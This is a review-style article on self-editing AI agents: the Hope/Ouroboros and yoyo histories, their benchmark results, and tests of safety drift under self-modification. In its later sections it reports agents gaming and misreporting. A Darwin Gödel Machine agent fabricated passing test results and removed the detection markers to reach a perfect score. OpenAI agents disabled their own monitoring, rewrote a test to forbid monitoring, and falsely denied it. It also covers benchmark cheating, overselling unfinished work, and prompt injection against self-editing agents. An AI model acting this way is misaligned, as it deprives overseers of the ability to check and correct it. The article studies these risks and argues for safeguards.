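Hope also keeps a register of recurring faults, with 40 types and 659 recurrences. That is about 16 per type, which is high for an agent whose constitution requires it to fix classes of error and not just single cases. The totals don't show how many recurrences came after a repair. Either the agent often waited a long time before making a repair, or many repairs didn't stop the fault from returning.

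### Two repairs

Razzhigaev and colleagues describe two of Hope's repairs. In the first, people in public channels noticed that the agent occasionally sent the same message twice. The agent traced this to a part of the code that could send a message a second time, and added a check to the public output that blocks exact duplicates. This check would not catch a repeated message with one word changed.

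The agent found the other fault itself. Its deep self-review tasks kept stopping because the review material had become too large for the model's context window, although the error suggested that the model was unavailable. The agent replaced the code that assembled this material with a version that limits its size. The new code ranks files by how central they are in the network of imports (which files use code from which others) and keeps the most connected ones. It also estimates size differently depending on which company supplies the model.

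This repair solves a problem that any self-editing agent faces as its code grows. At roughly ten tokens per line, Hope's 175,755 lines would take about 1.8 million tokens, more than most models can read at once. The review can now run again, but it ranks files and has a size limit, so it must leave some out. It is now more likely to miss a fault in a file that few others import.

Both repairs changed code that handles the agent's later work, so they are clear cases of self-modification in ordinary use. The paper does not report how often either fault occurred before and after the repair.

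Razzhigaev and colleagues also describe an incident in which nearly all the uncommitted files in the agent's working copy were lost. A rescue mechanism already in the code activated before the operator reset the system. They take this as a reason to keep the power to stop the agent outside the code it edits, because code that preserves the agent's work could otherwise interfere with a reset. They report no case of the agent resisting shutdown.

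### What the benchmark results measure

Ouroboros's strong benchmark scores provide little evidence of the value of its self-editing, because the tests used frozen versions of the released scaffold with evolution switched off. The scores also don't apply to Hope, whose code belongs to a related but separate line of development.

| Benchmark | Ouroboros | Compared with | Same base model? |
|---|---|---|---|
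| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 86.7% (Claude Opus 5) | Claude Code, 83.8% (Claude Fable 5) | No |
| OSWorld-Verified, operating a desktop computer | 90.7% (Claude Opus 5) | Intelligence-Indeed agent, 90.2% | Not stated |
| SWE-bench Pro | 58.2% | Codex, 59.4% | Yes, GPT-5.6 Luna |
| GAIA, questions that require web search and other tools | 78.2% | Claude Code, 78.8% | Yes, Claude Sonnet 5 |
| CL-Bench | 0.230 | Claude Code, 0.186 | Yes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

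On Terminal-Bench, the two systems use different scaffolds and different models, so the lead could come from either. The lead is also statistically weaker than Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest. They ran each of the 89 tasks five times, for 445 trials, and describe the score as about two standard errors above Claude Code's, but that calculation treats Claude Code's score as exact. If both scores have a similar error, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points, so the 2.9-point lead is only about 1.2 standard errors. On OSWorld-Verified, the lead is half a point, or fewer than two of the 361 tasks.

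The comparison with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is more careful. The names of the SWE-bench Pro tasks reveal which commit fixed the original bug, and both agents sometimes found the reference solution through web search or the Git history. Razzhigaev and colleagues removed every task where either agent had found the solution this way, leaving 655 tasks. They report that this reversed the conclusion suggested by the raw scores. On the remaining tasks, the agent was 1.2 points behind Codex, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The published p-value of 0.40 implies a plausible range from about 4 points worse than Codex to 1.6 points better.

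With the same base model, Ouroboros roughly tied with human-built scaffolds on SWE-bench Pro and GAIA. It led on CL-Bench, where it depended on stored memory. Some of the stored lessons became outdated, and the agent sometimes retrieved lessons from the wrong subject or wrote down a useful lesson only after the task it would have helped with.

Matching Codex and Claude Code is a good result for a scaffold that an agent largely wrote. But the paper gives no score for the original version of Ouroboros, before it had edited itself. With the same model, the edits may have raised its SWE-bench Pro score a lot or not at all. Some later fixes came from problems in earlier benchmark runs, such as a fault that let agents operate the wrong virtual machine on OSWorld, so people and the agent had opportunities to adapt the scaffold to the tests.

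### yoyo's growth

yoyo's code has grown at a remarkable pace. yologdev reported over 18,000 lines on Day 19, and yologdev's *yoyo-agent 0.1.7* gives over 31,000 for Day 24. A later README from yologdev puts the total above 42,000 on Day 37, and by Day 107, according to yologdev, it had passed 100,000.

| Day | Lines of code | Tests | Lines added per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
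| 0 | about 200 | not reported | |
| 19 | 18,000 | 832 | 940 |
| 24 | 31,000 | 1,346 | 2,600 |
| 37 | 42,000 | 1,700 | 850 |
| 107 | 100,000 | 3,800 | 830 |

Line counts are a poor measure of what the agent can do. According to the journal that yologdev publishes, the agent split a large file into parts on Day 22 but left the original code in place, then deleted more than 3,000 duplicate lines later that day. On Day 38, the main file for handling commands had 3,383 lines, of which only 746 handled commands. Almost all the rest were tests, many for code that had moved elsewhere.

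Commit counts are also a weak measure of how much an agent changed its code. By Day 107 yoyo's repository had 2,728 commits, or about 25 a day, nearly four times Hope's rate, but these included plans and assessments. One session on Day 42 produced thirty commits and no lasting change to the code, because the same plan was added to the repository and removed thirteen times.

yoyo is much cheaper to run than Hope. yologdev's *Economics* estimates $300 to $750 a month for three sessions a day, and the creator was paying all of it at the time. Hope's models cost about $20,000 a month, although much of that may have gone to conversation.

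### Features that passed their tests and did not work

yoyo's journal is most useful as a record of what its gate missed. On Day 24, the agent added an option to log every tool call and wrote eight tests for it. Ten days later, it discovered that the option had never done anything. The program accepted the setting, but no code passed it on to the part that writes the log. The tests had checked how the log shortens long text, so they passed anyway.

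Several other features failed in similar ways:

- A command to update yoyo had two values the wrong way round, so it would never have detected a newer version. The agent found this the next day.
- Support for connecting outside tools failed with a widely used file server, because two of the server's tools had the same names as yoyo's own. The model provider rejected the first request, which ended the session. The agent had written about this feature for almost two weeks before it found the fault.
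- On Day 48, typing "yoyo help" in a terminal produced no response. The help system worked, but only for someone who had already started the program's interactive mode.

In each case, the separate parts worked or had tests, but the connection between them was faulty, which a person would have noticed by trying the feature once. The same agent writes the code and the tests, so it can easily overlook the same connection in both.

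### Faults that came back

Some of yoyo's bugs returned after the agent had apparently fixed them. Computers store accented letters, emoji and Japanese characters as several bytes each, and a Rust program crashes if it cuts text in the middle of a character. The agent fixed one such crash on Day 25 and more on Day 36, when it searched seven files for the same mistake. The journal then described the whole codebase as safe, but the release notes from yologdev list further fixes for the same bug on Days 101 and 102.

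Unreliable tests also came back. On Day 26, the agent fixed tests that failed about one time in three when they ran in parallel. It fixed others on Day 42, and the release notes list more such fixes between Days 110 and 125. Unreliable tests matter more in a self-editing agent than in ordinary software because an edit must pass the tests to be kept. A random failure can cause a good edit to be rejected, and the agent may then spend a session looking for a mistake that isn't there.

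The agent tended to put off difficult jobs. One was adding an automatic switch to another model provider when the first one fails. The agent wrote six plans for this, two of them in sessions that produced nothing else, and made three attempts that were reverted. It succeeded on Day 31 with a change that added only 177 lines. It did not start asking for the user's permission before editing files until Day 15, ten days after the journal first mentions the idea. The journal repeatedly described such delays as avoidance, but they continued.

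A person corrected one of the agent's larger mistakes. The agent had concluded that the hourly timer was killing running sessions, and over several sessions it built a system of time limits to prevent this. On Day 40, the person pointed out that the canceled runs had been waiting in a queue and had never started. The agent checked the logs, agreed and closed the issue, but left the unused code in the program.

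The journal contains errors about its own history. For example, two entries from Day 28 disagree about whether version 0.1.4 fixed an error in how the agent calculated its context window. According to the morning entry it did not, but according to an afternoon entry it did.

### Outside users and the latest state

The agent released version 0.1.0 on Day 19, and the journal recorded seven downloads that day. Within two days, users had found two serious bugs, which yologdev's *yoyo-evolve v0.1.1* lists as fixed. The program sent images to the model as plain text, so the model could not see them, and it displayed each answer all at once instead of as the model produced it. According to the journal, the agent had tested its image encoding but had never sent an image. Another user later reported that a loading animation hid the program's permission requests.

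These reports came from people who used yoyo for their own work, a source of evidence the loop otherwise lacks. Two strangers also sponsored the project, one with $200 and the other with $1,000. But the reports and sponsorships don't show whether a developer would choose yoyo over Claude Code, as its goal requires, and the project has published no comparison of the two on the same tasks.

The work continued through the summer. Between Days 87 and 132, the agent learned to run up to ten helper agents at once and built a system that predicts which files are likely to break and checks those predictions against later faults. It also fixed a problem that had made it stop partway through a plan until the user told it to continue. The newest session listed with yologdev's *yoyo-evolve v0.1.7* is from Day 179, in late August 2026. It is unclear whether the loop was still running at the end of the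 year.

### What one history can establish

Hope and yoyo show that an agent can keep editing its own code for more than five months and still work, at least when people pay for it, maintain its controls and point out some of its mistakes. The records also show that certain faults can get through a gate.

These records cannot show how common it is for an agent to survive months of modifying itself. Razzhigaev and colleagues describe Hope as one of multiple deployments of Ouroboros, and the longest-running one that is publicly documented. An agent that broke itself in its first week would be less likely to become the subject of a paper. Estimating the failure rate would require records of every copy ever started, including those that were abandoned.

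The records also can't be used to separate the effect of the edits from the effects of other changes. Over several months, companies release better models, and an agent may switch to one. Ouroboros routes model changes through the operator's control channel because they could alter the agent's abilities and its willingness to refuse requests. According to yologdev, yoyo's session script used Claude Opus 4.6 by default in the spring. By July, the program supported newer models. If either agent improved, a change of model could be the cause.

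Both accounts come from people with an interest in the result. Anyone can inspect yoyo's commits, and comparing its journal entries with each other and with the release notes revealed errors in the journal. Hope's review figures come from an edited export of internal records, and its private conversations are unpublished, so outsiders cannot check the block rate in the same way. The admissions of failure in both accounts are more credible than the claims of success, because the builders had less reason to invent them.

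Better evidence would not be difficult to get. Git preserves the earlier versions of yoyo, so someone could measure how much the edits between Day 24 and Day 107 helped by running both versions on the same new tasks with the same model. Running several copies from the same starting point would show how much their histories differ by chance. Of ten copies, five could use the present gate and five a gate that also requires each edit to pass benchmark tasks. At the estimated rate, running all ten for three months would cost $9,000 to $22,500, no more than about the price of one Darwin Gödel Machine search.

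## Reported failures and tests of unsafe drift

Most of the faults recorded for yoyo and Hope are ordinary bugs. In some other projects, agents reported work they had not done or weakened a check on their own behavior. Researchers have begun to test whether agents become less safe as they modify themselves.

### Invented test results in the Darwin Gödel Machine

In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, although no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues published an example from work on the Django project in which the agent listed six tests as having passed in 0.001 seconds and explained what each one had verified. Such a log then became part of the agent's context. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which took part in the research, the agent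 later treated its code as having passed the tests.

Zhang and colleagues tested in a side experiment whether the loop could fix this, replacing the coding score with a score for genuine tool use. Each version of the agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. They considered three enough because a version that invents results in one task is likely to do so in others. A task earned up to one point if the log contained no invented tool use, and up to one more if the agent had also used tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, between 0 and 2.

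To detect inventions, the scaffold put special markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. A model imitating those log entries would copy the markers too, so a marker in the model's own text revealed a fake. The researchers told the agent not to change the markers. They also hid the checking code from it, because objective hacking was more frequent when the agent could see that code. (Objective hacking means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure.)

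Over 150 rounds, the loop produced two promising versions. One scored 1.67 without objective hacking. The versions it descended from had improved the logging of tool use and tried several remedies, such as deleting invented results from the text. The other scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits, the second of which removed the markers from the log, so the detector had nothing to find even if the model kept inventing results.

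The researchers caught this because the archive records every change in a version's history. The edit replaced the markers with structured records, and a comment in the code describes it as a change of format, so a reader who didn't know what the markers were for could easily have taken it for routine tidying.

It is unclear whether the model made this edit to raise its score. A loop that tries many edits and favors high scorers will tend to find one that breaks the detector, even if the model made that edit for another reason. Still, the edit violated a direct instruction. Hiding the checking code did not protect the score, because the checks relied on markers in code that the agent could edit.

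In STOP, Zelikman and colleagues found that 0.42% of 10,000 programs written by GPT-4 dropped a safety restriction.

An agent can also pass a benchmark task by taking a shortcut, without editing the scaffold. Razzhigaev and colleagues audited the 445 trials in their Terminal-Bench run and found one such case. The task was to build a process that publishes files from a Git repository to a website, but the agent put content in the website's folder without completing the process. The researchers asked the benchmark's maintainers to count the trial as a failure.

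### Tests before and after self-modification

Individual cases cannot show how often self-modification makes agents less safe. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured this separately for changes to an agent's control flow, memory, tools and weights. The table gives their main results for the first three, along with the effect of adding a short safety instruction to the prompt:

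| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control flow | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools built from outside code | Projects with hidden malicious code refused | No earlier version | 7.3% | 69.0% |

The control-flow result is the most relevant to agents that rewrite their own code, although a separate program, AFlow, made the edits. AFlow spent 20 rounds adjusting the steps an agent follows to help it solve more short Python problems. The best version wrote three answers independently and chose among them.

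The selection step in this seemingly harmless edit favored detailed answers. For one harmful request, it selected a working malicious program over a harmless simulation. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine also makes several attempts and picks one, so a similar edit could have the same side effect there.

In the memory experiment, a coding agent worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and saved strategies from that work, while its code stayed the same. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused far fewer harmful requests, and the share of such requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

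Memory can also change an agent abruptly. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the agent's safety was stable until about round 60. Shortly before that, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then adopted the rule that refunds bring high ratings.

The tool experiments tested two risks. In one test, agents had to decide whether to turn software projects containing hidden malicious code into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of the projects.

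In the other experiment, eight models each did 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to build a tool, and the second was similar but had a security risk. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time, either because the tool was vulnerable or because they used a sound tool without a necessary check. Neither experiment compared an agent before and after editing, so these figures measure how unsafe the new tools were, not how much the agent had changed.

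Shao and colleagues tested changes to models' weights, which are outside the scaffold. Every model they trained on data it had generated itself became less safe. Additional safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models: Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. The agent is a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. It is not a coding agent, but like one, it can edit its standing instructions, its memory procedures, or its tools and skills.

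The benchmark has 480 tasks in 48 sequences. Each sequence starts with five ordinary tasks, during which the agent gets feedback and may edit one of those parts. The researchers then switch off editing and give the agent five safety tests, such as a request where it should withhold private details from the recipient. Every test can be completed safely, and an unmodified copy of the agent takes the same tests.

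The modified agents completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unmodified ones. The modified agents also behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests (43.9%), while the unmodified agents never did.

That contrast greatly exaggerates the effect of self-modification, because an automatic search rewrote each test up to five times to find a version that the modified agent failed and the unmodified one passed. A fairer comparison counts every version the search tried. The modified agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unmodified agents failed 833 (24%), so self-modification raised the number of failures by about a third. Neither percentage is a failure rate for ordinary use, because the search was designed to find failures. Kimi K2.5 judged all the results, including its own.

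Edits to tools and skills led to the most failures in the final tests (55.8%), followed by edits to instructions (38.8%) and memory (37.1%). One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only when the caller requested it. Das and colleagues attribute each failure to the agent's edits as a whole. To attribute a failure to one edit, they would have to test an agent that differed only in that edit.

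Other tests examine how far a stored risk can spread. *HarnessSafe* (2026) describes 328 cases, including some where a risk moves from memory into a reusable skill or from one agent to its helpers. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, lists several more tests, such as SkillMisevo-Bench, which checks whether a skill the agent wrote carries over into a clean session.

### Habits that a loop inherits from its model

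The base model writes the edits, so a model that cheats on ordinary tasks may also cheat when its task is to improve itself. The security company Gray Swan compares models on cheating and other risks in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the cheating rate across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

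Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, gave agents difficult assignments in ten categories, with a forbidden shortcut within reach. In software engineering, the agent had to fix a bug from its description, and looking for the existing fix counted as cheating. Three models appear in both sets of results:

| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench, all categories | CheatBench, software engineering |
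|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% | 5% |

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the kind of task. GPT-6 Sol cheated 72% of the time overall but never in software engineering, where another model cheated 68% of the time. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score means only that the agent did not take the opportunities they had planted. Reminders such as "Don't cheat!" often reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

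Even a low rate of cheating matters in a loop that makes many edits. If a model cheated on 0.8% of edits, independently each time, the chance of at least one such edit in 80 rounds would be 47%. At 4.1%, it would be 96%. The true rate for self-edits could be much lower, since these tests are designed to elicit cheating. But a loop that selects versions by score will favor those that cheat successfully, and later versions can inherit the cheat.

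*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes an evaluation of 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents doing ordinary work. Of the sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset, 1.9% contained a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission, and 1.8% contained a severe case of overselling success, such as declaring unfinished work done.

OpenAI disclosed two cases of the first kind in October 2026. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), a report by ABC, the agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the systems that watch for misbehavior. One agent, which had been told not to send messages during an earlier search, turned off automatic safety alerts. The other removed a monitor while copying the design of an existing program, then falsely denied it.

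According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI did not rate either case as one of its most severe and said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. The agents were doing ordinary engineering work, not running a self-improvement loop, which gives an agent many more chances to edit code that controls or monitors agents.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

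Unlike an ordinary coding agent's mistakes, a mistake that an agent makes in its own scaffold affects every later task, including any attempt to repair it. Builders therefore run mechanical checks before adopting an edit and keep earlier versions to fall back on.

These measures help keep an agent working. ELITE without its checks, for example, ended more than 10 points below its starting agent. The measures offer less protection against unsafe edits, because a tool that reveals private details by default can still compile and pass its tests. Shao and colleagues recommend scanning each new tool for vulnerabilities and having a model check it again when the agent reuses it in a new setting, but did not test this.

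Self-editing also lets an agent change the tests its edits must pass. When OpenAI's agent removed the monitor, it also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required there to be no monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). Builders can prevent this by keeping tests and scoring code where the agent cannot edit them. Anything the scoring code relies on, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers, needs the same protection.

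A reviewing model can catch some of the remaining cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on by editing the test files or writing the expected answers into the program. A language model was highly effective at detecting clear cases of cheating, and adding hidden tests improved detection very little.

Review is less reliable when cheating is harder to recognize. OpenAI already required automatic review of its coding agents' internal work and expected the reviewer to block attempts to bypass security measures. It has now given the reviewer specific instructions about monitoring.

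A reviewer built on a similar model may also share the agent's blind spots. In the case of the removed monitor, the main agent gave the job to a helper, and both took a loosely worded instruction as permission to remove it. In the other case, the helper warned against turning off the alerts but turned them off when the main agent ordered it to. Even a panel of several models, as in Ouroboros's commit gate, may not remove the risk of shared blind spots.

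Das and colleagues tested a monitor that checked Kimi K2.5's reasoning using a different company's model. Two small classifiers picked out suspicious passages, and GPT 5.6 Sol then judged whether each was likely to lead to harm. The monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones.

A monitor that read the agent's reasoning caught about 90% of the failures that came from edited instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those from edited tools. The reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in a tool's code, so a monitor for a self-editing agent also needs to inspect code and outputs.

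Self-editing agents that accept public suggestions are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the agent will read. In an ordinary agent, a successful attack may affect only one task, but a self-editing agent could write the attacker's instructions into its own code or memory. The planning prompt in yoyo tells the model not to trust public issues, and Ouroboros prevents public messages from directly triggering a commit.

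Warnings help but are not reliable. In the experiment with hidden malicious code, a prompt asking the agent to assess each project's safety raised the best refusal rate from 7.3% to 69.0%, but even at that rate the agent accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects.

Attack success rates also vary widely between models. In Gray Swan's tests, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The rate for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

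Blocking direct commits is a stronger control than a warning because it does not depend on the model's judgment. But an attacker can still try to persuade the agent to make the change itself.

Isolation limits the damage when other safeguards fail. Zhang and colleagues ran every Darwin Gödel Machine agent in a sandbox, an environment separated from the rest of the computer, with strict time limits and little network access. They did not use the resulting agents for real development work. A long-running agent like Hope cannot be isolated to that degree because its purpose is to communicate with the public.

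### Can people check every change?

One reply to these concerns is that version control makes every change visible and reversible. The Darwin Gödel Machine supports this, since researchers could see in its stored history that the markers had been removed and could discard that version. Changes to a scaffold written in ordinary code are easier to inspect than changes to a model's weights.

But someone has to review the changes. Hope made about seven commits a day to its own code, and yoyo's repository gained about 25 commits a day of all kinds. At ten minutes each, a person would need more than an hour a day to review Hope's and about four hours to review yoyo's. Few people would run a self-editing agent if it required that much attention. Builders can have models review the changes instead, but those models may miss the same problems the agent does.

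A reviewer can also read a change without recognizing its effects. AFlow's optimized workflow looked harmless, and the strategies that made a coding agent refuse fewer harmful requests came from ordinary bug fixing.

An old edit becomes harder to reverse once later edits depend on it. In their survey, Zhou and colleagues note that changes to an agent's architecture can influence more of its decisions than changes to a stored note or tool, and are harder to trace or undo. Git makes it possible to remove one edit, rerun the agent and see whether a fault disappears, but this could take many runs when hundreds of edits affect one another.

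A more practical check is to test the agent's behavior at regular intervals, as Shao and colleagues did when they gave an agent the same harmful requests before and after it accumulated memories. A drop in refusals would reveal a problem even if no single edit looked suspicious. People could then focus on the changes made since the last good result. The loop should not use this test to select edits, because it may favor versions that pass without being safer.
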